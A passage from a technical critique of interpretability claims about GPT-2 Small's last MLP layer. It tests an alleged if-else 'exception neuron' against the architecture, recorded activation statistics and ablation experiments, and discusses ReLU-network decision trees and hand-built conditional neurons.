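### Zeroing, scaling and skipping

Many networks use a simpler function than GELU, the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron with a negative input adds nothing to the layer's sum. The line "if the input is positive, add this neuron's vector" is therefore exactly right, even though the network does the multiplication either way. But the condition affects only that neuron's term in the sum.

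With a multiplicative gate, one quantity controls the effect of another. The language models that Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Kolpona*, edited have MLP layers of this kind, called SwiGLU layers. Each neuron adds

$$\Delta(x) = u \,\,\text{silu}(g \cdot x)\,(p \cdot x)$$

to the residual stream, where silu is a smooth function shaped much like GELU. If $g \cdot x$ is strongly negative, the first factor is close to zero and hardly anything of $p \cdot x$ gets through. Here "if" means "scale by", and an experimenter who forced the gate open would let the other signal pass. GPT-2's MLP neurons have no second factor for a gate to control.

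Only a *mixture-of-experts* model branches in the programmer's sense. It has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. The model runs the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. If we override the router's choice, the model processes the token with different weights.

The exception neuron, N2123, doesn't activate the rest of its layer, which runs whatever N2123 outputs. Balogh says it detects tokens that need more than the default and activates the full computation, and he compares it to load balancing in mixture-of-experts models. The role he describes is closer to the router's, since load balancing spreads tokens evenly over the experts.

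### Why every ReLU network is also an if-else tree

There is a precise sense in which any ReLU network consists of if-else branches. For one hidden layer, ignoring biases, we can write

$$W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_0 x) = W_1\,\text{diag}(a)\,W_0\,x$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ has a positive input and 0 otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, the three matrices multiply out to a single matrix, and the network is just a linear function of $x$. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, turns this into a tree. The tree tests the first neuron's input, then the second's, and so on through the layer. It works out the combined matrix for the resulting pattern, uses that to test the next layer's neurons, and ends in one linear function per leaf.

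Aytekin's smallest example is a network trained to compute $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four hidden neurons (with a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.3 instead of zeroing them), so the full tree has 16 leaves. Most of these are unreachable, because no number is both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Five remain:

```
if   x < -1.16:  y = -3.67x - 3.22
elif x <  0.11:  y = -1.00x - 0.12
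elif x <  0.32:  y =  2.37x - 0.50
elif x <= 1:     y =  0.55x + 0.09
else:            y =  3.47x - 2.83
```

Apart from rounding, this is the whole network. The boundaries aren't symmetric around zero, so the network did not learn the symmetry of $x^2$, as Aytekin notes. The branches are also less abrupt than they look, because neighbouring formulas give the same value at their shared boundary. At $x = 1$, for example, the last two both give 0.64.

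The tree explains very little about larger networks, partly because of its size. Aytekin acknowledges that a first layer with 64 neurons can already produce $2^{64}$ branches. If GPT-2's last MLP layer used ReLU, it would have $2^{3072}$ on/off patterns, a 925-digit number. (The tree would cover only the MLP layer. Attention multiplies parts of its input together, and layer normalisation divides by the input's spread, so neither is piecewise linear.) Many of these patterns could never occur, and Aytekin suggests also pruning those that no training example reaches. But if nearly every token had its own pattern, the pruned tree would be little more than a list of the tokens.

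The individual tests are also hard to read, because each one compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present a faster exact conversion in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. They concede that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the trees to score the importance of each input instead.

A more basic problem is that the tree exists whatever the network has learned. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network, even one with random weights, has an exactly equivalent tree. Saying that such a network contains if-else branches therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other. Balogh anticipates this objection and replies that his claim is about which neurons fire together and which exclude each other, a pattern he didn't find in an untrained GPT-2. That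 is a fair reply, but it supports a claim about activations rather than control.

The tree also misdescribes how the network is organised. It tests neurons one after another, while the network computes a whole layer at once, and testing them in any other order would give an equally exact tree. It gives every leaf its own formula, while the network builds all the formulas from the same few weights. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this sharing in a related type of network, where $M$ neurons can encode a tree with $2^M$ leaves. The tree also skips branches, and in the $x^2$ example it needs 2 multiplications or additions per input on average, against 16 for the network. Like the shortcut circuit and its program, the tree and the network produce the same outputs through different computations.

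### What changes with GELU

GPT-2 doesn't have even this exact tree, because its activation function, GELU, is curved. Aytekin claims in the abstract that a network with any activation function can be written as a tree, but treats smooth functions as having infinitely many linear pieces. A single neuron then needs infinitely many branches, which Aytekin acknowledges may not be useful. A few straight pieces can approximate the curve, but the tree then no longer matches the network exactly. Monke and colleagues warn that a close approximation may need too many pieces for the conversion to be feasible. Balogh describes GPT-2's neurons as "piecewise-linear (GELU)", but the theorem he starts from holds exactly only for piecewise-linear functions, and GELU isn't one.

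The difference hardly matters for inputs far from zero, but near zero the word "silent" is imprecise. At an input of −0.75, the function returns about −0.17, so a neuron that counts as silent can contribute more, in absolute terms, than one that barely passes the threshold of 0.1.

Balogh's two papers also treat this dip differently. The March paper counts a neuron as firing if its activation is above 0.1, while the April paper applies that threshold to the activation's absolute value. A neuron with an input of −1 returns −0.16, so it fires only under the April definition. Any listing that uses the word "fires" should give the exact test.

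### Checking for a path

Whichever sense of "if" an author intends, the condition can only control the branch body if its value reaches the body. We can check this without running the model, by drawing an arrow from each quantity to everything that takes it as an input and looking for a route from the condition to the body. In GPT-2, the answer depends on where the two are:

| Condition | Branch body | Is there a path? |
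|---|---|---|
| A neuron in an MLP layer | Other neurons in the same layer | No |
| A neuron in an MLP layer | A later layer, same token | Yes, through the residual stream |
| The output of an attention layer | The MLP layer in the same block | Yes |
| An activation at one token | A later layer at a later token | Yes, through attention |
| An activation at one token | Anything at an earlier token | No |

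The condition cannot control the body without a path from one to the other, no matter how much data seems to suggest that it does. A path is not sufficient, though, because the weights along it may be so small that nothing useful gets through.

Balogh's April listing fails this check because the neurons in layer 11 all take the same vector $x$ as input and none receives another's output. N2123 therefore cannot switch on the other Core neurons, the Differentiators or the Specialists, and forcing it to any value would leave their activations unchanged.

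The March listing has the same problem. Balogh calls N2821 a "gateway" that controls access to the nonlinear correction, because it fires in 19 of the 20 patterns most overrepresented among barely nonlinear tokens. But it is also in layer 11, so it can't gate other neurons in that layer. He also reports gateway neurons in layers 1 to 3, such as N2882 in layer 1. A claim that N2882 controls something in layer 2 would pass the check and be worth testing.

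A neuron can also affect the output indirectly, through the final normalisation. After layer 11, GPT-2 normalises the residual stream again, partly by dividing the whole vector by its spread, and then computes the token scores. A neuron that makes the vector larger therefore shrinks the contribution of every other component. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) finds neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer that affect the output mainly in this way. Their vectors lie mostly in directions that barely affect the scores directly. When *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the spread of the predicted probabilities changed disproportionately more than the prediction loss did.

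So neurons in the last layer can interact, but only through a rescaling of the whole vector. A listing of the form "if this neuron fires, make the prediction less confident" could therefore be accurate. The exception handler would need to turn on twenty selected neurons and leave the others alone, which the rescaling can't do. There is also no sign that N2123 works as a confidence neuron, since forcing it on has no measurable effect on perplexity.

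### The common cause in layer 11

If the neurons in layer 11 can't influence each other's activations, their joint firing must come from the input they share. Two street lamps with their own light sensors come on together at dusk, but unplugging one doesn't turn off the other. Similarly, two neurons whose input weights point in similar directions will fire on mostly the same tokens. If the weights point in opposite directions, the neurons will tend not to fire together. Balogh's argument about complementary input weights is this kind of explanation, and it implies that N2123 and the consensus neurons respond separately to $x$.

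A real branch condition would therefore have to be a property of $x$, produced by the attention layer in the same block and everything before it. A listing that respects the architecture would look like this, with `w[j]` for neuron j's row of input weights:

```
for each neuron j in layer 11:      # all 3,072, in any order
    a[j] = GELU(w[j]·x + b[j])
output = b_proj + sum of a[j] * v[j]

# where x has property P, N2123 is usually active
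# and the output is usually large
```

Finding P is the difficult part. One candidate, from the April paper, is the model's uncertainty before the layer runs. If we compute a prediction without the last MLP layer, the most likely next word has an average probability of 0.249 where all seven consensus neurons fire and 0.057 where none does. So P might be "attention hasn't made any next word likely".

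The March paper reports the opposite. Tokens where no consensus neuron fires are mostly function words whose next word is easy to predict, with a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 39.5 where all seven fire. The different definitions of firing may explain part of this conflict, because they put different tokens in the two groups. Until someone resolves it, "uncertain" is only a guess at P. Testing that guess would require changing the model's uncertainty in $x$ and checking whether the layer's output changes as predicted.

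### Conditionals that people built by hand

Transformers can contain conditions that do control something. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, chose the weights of a transformer so that it executes programs. The input contains the program's instructions, its memory and a *program counter*, which holds the address of the next instruction. After each pass, the output becomes the next input. To carry out "if m ≤ 0, go to instruction i", where m is an integer in memory, an MLP layer first computes a flag:

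$$\text{flag} = 1 - \text{ReLU}(m) + \text{ReLU}(m - 1)$$

The flag is 1 if $m$ is zero or negative and 0 if $m$ is 1 or more. Addresses are vectors of +1s and −1s. The network has both possible next addresses available, $p_i$ for the jump and $p_{\text{PC}+1}$ for the following instruction, and combines them:

$$p_{\text{next}} = 2\,\text{ReLU}(p_{\text{PC}+1} - \text{flag}) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(p_i - (1 - \text{flag})) - 1$$

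If the flag is 1, subtracting it leaves no positive entry in $p_{\text{PC}+1}$, so ReLU erases that address and the result is $p_i$. If the flag is 0, ReLU erases $p_i$ instead, and the result is $p_{\text{PC}+1}$. Changing the flag by hand would therefore change the next address.

The whole operation takes two transformer layers, because the network has to compute the flag before it can use it. Layer 11 lacks this path from a flag to a later computation that uses it. Within a pass, the network still computes results for both addresses and hides one. But on the next pass it copies only the instruction at the chosen address into its workspace, so the program does skip the other instruction. Giannou and colleagues caution that their construction has nothing in common with the way real language models are trained. It shows what a working conditional needs, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 has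 one.

Farazi and colleagues wrote conditionals into trained models to remove bad habits in code for digital circuits. They used the SwiGLU neuron described above and chose all three of its vectors by hand. The trigger $g$ determines where the neuron is active, $p$ determines what it measures there, and $u$ determines which tokens' scores it changes. They based $g$ on the difference between the model's average state where a habit begins and its average state elsewhere. One neuron pair in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B responds to the word "output" in a list of ports, then raises the score of "reg" and lowers that of "logic". Duplicate declarations fell from 27 to 3 in their practice runs.

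Even here the off state isn't perfectly off. If $g \cdot x$ is at or below $-\tau$, for any $\tau$ of at least 1, the neuron's leftover output is at most

$$\tau e^{-\tau}\,|p \cdot x|\,\|u\|$$

At $\tau = 10$, the factor in front is about 0.0005. The researchers set their triggers well below the threshold on ordinary text and counted how often the triggers fired on several hundred thousand ordinary positions. They discarded one early edit because its trigger was too shallow and the neuron affected every position through the final normalisation.

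Some of their programs are relays, in which the condition and the action are in different layers. A neuron in layer 19 detects that the model is looping in its reasoning and writes a marker to the residual stream. A neuron in layer 31 reads the marker and ends the loop. With this relay, the number of answers that hit the token limit fell from 39 to 9 out of 512. The people who wrote the neurons know which weights connect the condition to the body in the listing "if looping: stop". Someone who proposes a similar listing for a trained network has to find the corresponding weights.

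## Checking the condition against recorded activations

In the GPT-2 example, recorded activations are enough to check whether the exception neuron fires on the tokens where the consensus neurons are silent, and whether the neurons listed under the "if" are more active on those tokens than elsewhere. A listing that fails either test is wrong even as a summary of correlations. Passing both supports only the claim about activations, because neurons that read the same input can fire together without affecting each other.

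Most of the tests don't require running the model. Balogh's March paper includes enough token counts for readers to calculate several figures it doesn't report.

### Mutual exclusion and base rates

Balogh reports that N2123 and the consensus neuron N2 are 95.7% mutually exclusive. His score is

$$\text{exclusivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{tokens on which both fire}}{\text{tokens on which at least one fires}}$$

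N2 fires on 78.3% of tokens and N2123 on 11.3%. N2 therefore supplies most of the denominator, and a neuron as rarely active as N2123 can only overlap with a small part of it. If two neurons fire independently at rates $p$ and $q$, the expected score is

$$1 - \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

which comes to 89% for these two rates. Even if N2 fired on every token on which N2123 fires, so that they never excluded each other at all, the score would still be about 86%. The scale for this pair therefore starts at 86% and not at zero. An independent neuron that fired on only 1% of tokens would score 99% against N2.

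It is more informative to ask how often each consensus neuron fires when N2123 does, and how often when it doesn't. The last two columns here are calculations from the March tables:

| Neuron | Reported exclusivity with N2123 | Fires when N2123 fires | Fires when N2123 is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 95.7% | 32% | 84% |
| N2361 | 94.5% | 39% | 76% |
| N2460 | 96.8% | 25% | 86% |
| N2928 | 96.0% | 33% | 94% |
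| N1831 | 97.8% | 15% | 76% |
| N1245 | 97.2% | 22% | 86% |
| N2600 | 92.8% | 40% | 59% |

For six of the seven neurons, this is a strong negative association. For example, N2 fires on 18,259 of the roughly 56,500 tokens on which N2123 fires, but would fire on about 44,200 if the two were independent. The association is much weaker for N2600, which fires on 40% of these tokens compared with an expected 59%, although its exclusivity of 92.8% looks similar to the others. None of the seven pairs fits the phrase "a hard IF/ELSE", since each consensus neuron still fires on between 15% and 40% of the supposed exceptions.

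Balogh also gives a p-value below $10^{-300}$ for the pair and reports similar significance for the other six. These results rule out independence, but with half a million tokens, a far weaker association would too. The p-values don't show whether a neuron is nearly always silent when N2123 fires or only somewhat less active.

### Predicting the exception neuron from the consensus

The main result of the March paper is the *consensus gradient*. When none of the seven consensus neurons fires, N2123 fires on 94.7% of tokens. The rate falls with each additional one that fires, down to 0.5% when all seven do. The effect is large, but none of the seven fires on only 2.3% of all tokens.

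A branch condition has to be right in both directions. If the listing equates "consensus has broken down" with "the exception neuron fires", most breakdowns should come with firing (high *precision*) and most firing should come with a breakdown (high *recall*). How well it does depends on what counts as a breakdown. These are calculations from the March gradient table:

| Breakdown means that | Precision | Recall | Tokens classified correctly |
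|---|---|---|---|
| no consensus neuron fires | 95% | 19% | 91% |
| at most 1 fires | 88% | 47% | 93% |
| at most 2 fire | 76% | 67% | 94% |
| at most 3 fire | 58% | 78% | 91% |
| at most 4 fire | 38% | 88% | 83% |

Always guessing that N2123, the exception neuron, is silent would be right for 89% of tokens. Predicting that it fires when at most 2 consensus neurons fire is more accurate, so the consensus count does carry information about N2123. But the April listing describes its "else" branch as the case where at least 5 consensus neurons fire, which leaves "at most 4" for the exception. On the March data, the "at most 4" rule is less accurate than always guessing "silent", and N2123 doesn't fire on 62% of the tokens the rule classifies as exceptions.

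On a typical exception, the consensus neurons haven't all gone quiet either. When N2123 fires, an average of 2.1 of the seven are still firing. (Calculating this from the gradient table and from the pair counts gives the same answer, so the two tables at least agree with each other.)

The link between N2123 and nonlinearity needs the same check in both directions. N2123 fires on 80.7% of the highly nonlinear tokens and 0.4% of the linear ones. This comparison overstates how well it detects nonlinearity, because those groups are the top 5% and the bottom 25% of tokens, leaving out the 70% in between. N2123 fires on roughly one in ten of these middle tokens, which is enough to account for most of its activity. By calculation, only about 36% of the tokens on which it fires are highly nonlinear.

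We can also test whether the layer has two modes. The norm of its output averages 194.1 when no consensus neuron fires and 70.0 when all seven do. If the norm depended only on whether N2123 fires, it would have to be about 201 when N2123 fires and 69 when it doesn't to match those two averages. When exactly one consensus neuron fires, N2123 fires on 83.6% of tokens, so the average norm should be about 179, but Balogh measured 155.5. With two consensus neurons firing, the prediction is 144 and the measurement is 126.1. The norm must therefore also vary among tokens on which N2123 is in the same state, and a continuous dependence on the consensus count would describe these averages better than an "if" with two outcomes.

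### Classifier scores and their baselines

Balogh also trained classifiers to predict how nonlinear a token is from the activations of a few neurons. His three-level decision tree reached 80.7% accuracy against a baseline of 74.7%, which cuts the baseline's mistakes by slightly under a quarter. A deeper tree that sorts tokens into five categories of nonlinearity scored 34.7%, against a reported baseline of 25.2%.

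Another test compares on/off neuron values with continuous ones. Balogh used logistic regression to pick out the quarter of tokens with the largest nonlinear remainder. The regression classified 79.2% of tokens correctly with on/off values for eight neurons, and 78.8% with the full activations. He concludes that reducing the neurons to on and off loses essentially nothing, and cites this as evidence that the routing is binary.

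But a classifier that always answered "not in the top quarter" would be right 75% of the time. Both versions are only about four percentage points better than that, and a tie between two weak predictors doesn't show that the underlying decision is binary. The test also uses the eight neurons from the March listing, which leaves out N2123, so it doesn't measure how well the exception handler's own condition works.

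In a third test, Balogh predicted the size of the layer's output from the same eight neurons. The on/off values explained 22% of the variance and the continuous values explained 36%, so reducing the neurons to on/off does lose information about the output's size. He accepts this and describes the layer as "binary routing of continuous signals", though the evidence for continuous signals is stronger than the evidence for binary routing.

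### One neuron, two firing rates

N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens in the March paper and on 70.9% in the April paper, both times at a threshold of 0.1. Balogh's switch to absolute values in April may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. He writes that N2123's activations form two clusters in the April data, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. GELU never falls below −0.17, so taking the absolute value of a negative activation can't produce a value near 0.3. If the large cluster really is near 0.3, the March definition should have counted those activations as firing too.

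The papers also disagree at a threshold of 1.0, where the sign makes no difference. N2123 is above 1.0 on 6.2% of tokens in the March paper and 11.3% in the April paper, although both use the same model and text from the same source. Anyone with the weights could resolve this quickly by plotting a histogram of N2123's activations. Such a histogram is worth publishing with any claim that a neuron is either on or off.

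Within the March paper, the threshold matters less. Balogh tried five values from 0.01 to 1.0, and the consensus gradient fell at every step for each one. Average exclusivity rose with the threshold, from 94.1% to 99.3%, though some increase is automatic because neurons fire less often at higher thresholds. Correcting for base rates strengthens the case here. By a rough calculation, N2123 and the consensus neurons fire together about half as often as independent neurons would at the lowest threshold and about a seventh as often at the highest, so their large activations rarely coincide.

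The gradient is much weaker at a high threshold. The difference in N2123's firing rate between the two ends of the gradient falls from 94.3 percentage points at a threshold of 0.1 to 23.0 at 1.0. At 1.0, the average consensus neuron fires on 23.4% of tokens, so it is no longer on by default and its silence is no longer unusual.

The change of definition in April also affects the consensus neurons. All seven fire more often than in March, and N2600 rises from 57% of tokens (by calculation) to 79%. The share of tokens on which none of them fires drops from 2.3% to 0.1% (206 of 204,800). "Consensus breakdown" therefore refers to different sets of tokens in the two papers, so numbers from one can't be carried over to the other.

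In the April data, a calculated 11.3% of tokens activate at most four consensus neurons. Balogh assigns the same share of tokens to the exception path. If these were mostly the same tokens, the April listing's condition would be much better than the March figures suggest. But the two groups could contain different tokens, and the April paper has no table showing how many tokens are in both.

### Whether the "if" block is more active on exceptions

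If the twenty neurons inside the April listing's "if" block belong to an exception path, they should fire more often on exceptions than on other tokens. Balogh tests this with an *enrichment* ratio, which divides a neuron's firing rate on tokens where N2123 fires by its rate on all tokens. A ratio of 1 means the neuron fires at the same rate on those tokens as it does overall.

| Neuron | Group | Rate on all tokens | Rate when N2123 fires | Enrichment |
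|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2123 | Core | 70.9% | 100.0% | 1.41 |
| N584 | Differentiator | 6.2% | 8.3% | 1.33 |
| N2378 | Differentiator | 5.7% | 7.4% | 1.30 |
| N737 | Specialist | 4.0% | 4.9% | 1.22 |
| N1602 | Differentiator | 22.7% | 24.4% | 1.08 |
| N611 | Differentiator | 67.2% | 71.8% | 1.07 |

N2123's own ratio is trivial because the ratios are conditioned on N2123 firing. Balogh reports the other neurons' ratios only by group. Fifteen neurons have ratios between 0.98 and 1.01, and at least 13 of them must belong to the handler, so most neurons in the "if" block are about equally active whether or not N2123 fires.

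This test is limited by its low threshold, at which N2123 fires on 70.9% of tokens. Even a neuron that fired only when N2123 did would have a ratio of 1/0.709, or 1.41, which is the maximum possible. N584 and N2378 come close to this maximum. By calculation, about 95% and 92% of their firing occurs while N2123 is also firing. The listing has good evidence for these two, but the test should be repeated for the others at the threshold of 1.0 that defines the exception path.

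The result is most problematic for the Core neurons, which Balogh calls a "fused mega-neuron" because they overlap so heavily. He measures the overlap with the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of tokens on which both neurons fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. This equals 1 minus the exclusivity score, so base rates distort it in the same way. The similarity is at least 0.91 for every pair of Core neurons and reaches 0.998.

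Balogh points out that two independent neurons that each fire on 95% of tokens would have a similarity of only 0.90. But the Core neurons fire on 90–100% of exception tokens, and two independent neurons that fire on 99.9% of tokens would reach 0.998. The other four Core neurons also have enrichment ratios close to 1. The simplest explanation is that Balogh computed the overlaps on exception tokens only, and that these four neurons fire on almost all tokens. In that case they aren't part of an exception path, and they belong outside the listing's "if". Their firing rates on the remaining tokens would show whether this is right.

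### Random groups and an untrained network

Any choice of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active one might produce some gradient, so Balogh compared the real group with 1,000 random ones. Each had seven neurons that fire on more than half of tokens and one that fires on 1–10%. The real group's gradient was 94.3 percentage points, and the largest among the random groups was 53.5. Only 10 random groups had a larger ratio between the output sizes at the two ends of the gradient, but 220 had higher exclusivity, which Balogh takes to mean that exclusivity is partly a product of base rates.

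This is the best evidence that the pattern isn't an accident of how often the neurons fire. The pattern is also stable. When Balogh resampled the tokens 10,000 times, the gradient stayed between about 93.8 and 94.7 points in 95% of the samples. In April, he repeated the search for consensus neurons on a somewhat larger sample and found the same seven.

But the random groups didn't go through the same selection. Balogh chose N2123 and the seven consensus neurons because their firing rates shift most, in opposite directions, between linear and highly nonlinear tokens, so some opposition between them was almost guaranteed. A better control would rank the tokens by something unrelated to the MLP's nonlinearity, such as how common they are, and then search for eight neurons in the same way. If that search also found a steep gradient, the exception handler would be one of many such patterns in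 the layer. That is quite possible, because every neuron receives the same vector, and any strong direction in it will raise some neurons' activations and lower others'.

Balogh also repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 Small with random weights. However many consensus neurons are active in that network, N2123 fires on about 78% of tokens and the layer's output stays the same size. This rules out the explanation that the shape of GELU or the architecture automatically produces the gradient for these neurons. But Balogh appears to have used the same neuron numbers in the untrained network, where they refer to arbitrary neurons. To show that no such group exists before training, he would have to search the untrained network for one.

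### Testing the neuron labels

A label such as "clausal continuation" is also an activation claim, because it describes the kind of token on which a neuron fires. Balogh based the labels on the tokens where each neuron fires most often, and common tokens tend to dominate such lists whatever the neuron responds to. For N2123, the March list begins with "a", a comma, "the", "to", "of" and "that", which would also rank near the top of a list of the most common tokens in English text. An informative list would show how much more often the neuron fires on a given token than it does on average. For N2, which fires on 88.4% of tokens by the April definition, a list of the tokens on which it does not fire would be more informative.

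Function words also switch ends of the gradient between the two papers. In April, function words and punctuation dominate the tokens on which all seven consensus neurons fire, while paragraph breaks and rare word fragments make up 27% of the tokens on which none fire. If the new definition of firing caused the switch, a label based on such tokens isn't a stable description of the neuron.

Labels are easier to test when they state a rule. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that fires approximately if and only if the previous token contains a comma. A short script can check this on new text and count false positives and false negatives. Testing "discourse coherence", the April label for N1831, would first require a definition that someone could use to mark the relevant tokens without having seen the activations. Balogh suggests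 checking the March labels against an external part-of-speech tagger, which would work for "general punctuation" but not for most of the newer labels.

### Other layers and other models

Balogh predicts that the structure appears only at a model's last MLP layer. His evidence is a search across all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Outside layer 11, the last layer, no pair of neurons had a Jaccard similarity above 0.384, compared with 0.998 for the Core.

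But he also ran the automatic search on layer 11 itself, where the maximum was only 0.123 and no pair was above 0.5. The 0.998 comes from neurons he already knew about. The search missed the structure in the one layer where he believes it exists, so it can't show that the other layers lack it. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with his March analysis, in which he found an exception neuron with a steadily falling gradient in each of layers 7 to 11.

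The comparison with GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large has a different problem, because Balogh looked up the neurons by their numbers, which are arbitrary. We could shuffle the 3,072 neurons in a layer, along with their weights, and the model would compute the same function. In both larger models, the seven supposed consensus neurons are all silent at once on about 58% of tokens. These neurons are clearly not on by default, so the test had no consensus whose breakdown N2123 could have signalled. The test's failure is therefore not evidence for or against the exception handler in larger models.

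Gurnee and colleagues show how to match neurons properly. They used GPT-2 models that differ only in the random seed from which training started, and recorded every neuron over 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the best correlation available from random mixtures of neurons, and averaged over the set $M$ of other models:

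$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

Here $\rho$ is a correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ is one with a random mixture. Only 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 Small and 1.23% in GPT-2 Medium scored above 0.5, the threshold for calling a neuron universal. Most neurons therefore have no close counterpart even in a model with the same architecture and training data. Finding no counterpart for N2123 would be unremarkable, but a close match would be evidence that training tends to produce it. The universal neurons are mostly inactive, with occasional strong activations, which fits the March description of N2123 better than the description of the consensus neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the same method to five GPT-2 Small models at three points during training, which could also show when such a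 neuron appears.

The pattern might recur in other models without any neuron that matches N2123, in which case the search has to use a functional criterion. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* provides a good example, a criterion that picks out last-layer neurons with large output vectors that nevertheless change all the token scores by nearly the same amount. Because this definition doesn't mention a neuron number, the researchers could apply it first to GPT-2 Small and then to GPT-2 Medium and models from four other families, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2. They report broadly consistent results.

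For the exception handler, the equivalent test would be to repeat Balogh's original search in another model's last layer and measure the gradient on text not used in the search. The researcher should decide beforehand how steep the gradient has to be.

It would be best to start with versions of GPT-2 Small trained from other random seeds. They have the same 3,072 neurons per layer but different weights, while larger models differ in both, so testing them would help separate the effect of size from the effect of one training run. If the pattern appears in most seeds but not in GPT-2 Medium, that would favour Balogh's suggestion that limited capacity forces sharp switching. If it doesn't appear in the other seeds, the April listing describes one particular set of weights.

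## Testing the branch by intervention

A branch condition can match the recordings on nearly every token and still decide nothing. To find out whether it decides anything, we have to change its value by hand and see whether the network switches to the other branch. For the line "if the exception neuron fires, apply a large correction", this takes two experiments:

- On tokens where the neuron is silent, force it on. The large correction should appear, and whatever the "else" describes should stop.
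- On tokens where the neuron fires, force it off. The correction should disappear.

Forcing the neuron on tests whether its firing is sufficient for the correction, and forcing it off tests whether its firing is necessary. One can hold without the other. For example, if the network computed `if a or b`, forcing `a` on would always produce the correction, but forcing `a` off would change nothing on tokens where `b` is also true.

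Everything the condition isn't supposed to affect should keep its original value, including the text, the attention outputs and any parallel neurons outside the branch. The branch body must be able to change, because freezing it would guarantee a negative result.

The experimenter should also measure the effects described in the branch's body, not only the final prediction. The April listing implies that when N2123 fires, the Differentiators become more active, the layer's output grows and function words score higher. Perplexity could change without any of these effects, and it could also stay flat when all three occur. Finally, changing another neuron by the same amount shows how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the layer.

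### Choosing the replacement value

Forcing a neuron "off" or "on" requires a number, and experimenters usually get it in one of these ways:

| Replacement | Value | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The neuron may almost never be at zero on real text |
| Mean | The neuron's average over many tokens | The average may lie between the values it normally takes |
| Interchange | Its value on another, chosen token | The value is natural, but may not fit the other neurons' values |

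Zero is a reasonable "off" value for a rarely active neuron, but it is unusual for a consensus neuron, which is active on most tokens.

Replacing a neuron's value with its mean is a poor way to test a branch condition. Suppose a neuron is at 0 on 90% of tokens and at 2 on the other 10%. Its mean is 0.2, a value it never takes. If the firing threshold is 0.1, the replacement would make the condition true on every token, although the experimenter meant to remove the neuron's information.

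An interchange intervention avoids this, because the experimenter can take the value from a token where the condition has the opposite truth value. The copied value may still form an unnatural combination with the token's other activations. For example, copying a high value of N2123 into a token on which all seven consensus neurons fire creates a state that is rare in real text, though it does occur. The March table implies that N2123 fires on about 650 of the 129,513 tokens with full consensus, and does not fire on about 600 of the 11,358 tokens with none. These tokens separate N2123 from the consensus without any editing, so it would be worth looking at the layer's output on them before intervening.

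The choice of replacement value can change the result of removing the same component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several language models and measured how this changed the factor by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer, this factor shrank on 91% when the head's output was replaced with values from unrelated text, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. A smaller divisor enlarges every remaining contribution. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's score although the head had been pushing that score up, so someone who saw only the final score would have wrongly concluded that the head was harmful.

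To keep the network closer to its natural states, Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero replacement, or holding the normalisation fixed during the intervention.

### Results for layer 11

These are the main ablation results for GPT-2 Small from Balogh's two papers, averaged over all tokens unless the table says otherwise:

| Intervention | Change in perplexity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zero N2123 | under 0.1% | not given |
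| Force N2123 on for consensus tokens | not measurable | not given |
| Zero the 5 Core neurons | +0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Zero the 10 Differentiators | +1.3% | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| Zero the 5 Specialists | −0.3% | −0.6% to −0.1% |
| Zero all 20 handler neurons | +2.1% | 1.6% to 2.5% |
| Zero the whole MLP layer | +16.9% | not given |

The N2123 results are evidence against the line "if the exception neuron fires, apply a large correction". Zeroing N2123 is uninformative on full-consensus tokens, because it is already silent on 99.5% of them by the March definition. But Balogh reports a change of less than 0.1% at every level of consensus, including on tokens where no consensus neuron fires and N2123 usually does. Forcing N2123 on tests sufficiency more directly, and this had no measurable effect either. Balogh doesn't say what value he forced it to, which matters because 0.2 and 2 both count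 as "on".

Because N2123 can't affect the other neurons in its layer, these tests could only measure how much its own output vector matters. That vector matters very little, at least for average perplexity.

An average can hide effects in opposite directions, however, as it does for the Core group. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* avoids this problem by taking the absolute change in loss on each token before averaging:

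$$\text{TE}(j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|L(r) - L\big(r + (\bar a_j - a_j)\,v_j\big)\right|\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream after the last layer, $L$ is the loss on the next token, $\bar a_j$ is the neuron's mean activation and $v_j$ is its output vector. If N2123 helped on half of the tokens and did equal harm on the others, this measure would change even though perplexity would not. Nobody has reported this measure for N2123.

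### What a null result leaves open

If removing a component changes nothing, the component may be irrelevant. Other explanations are also possible, and for N2123 they are not equally plausible.

*Redundancy* means that other parts can do the same job. A network may have a backup that starts working only when the main component fails. The effect may also be *overdetermined*, meaning that several parts are active at once and each would be enough alone. The standard test for either case is to remove the parts together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each one separately.

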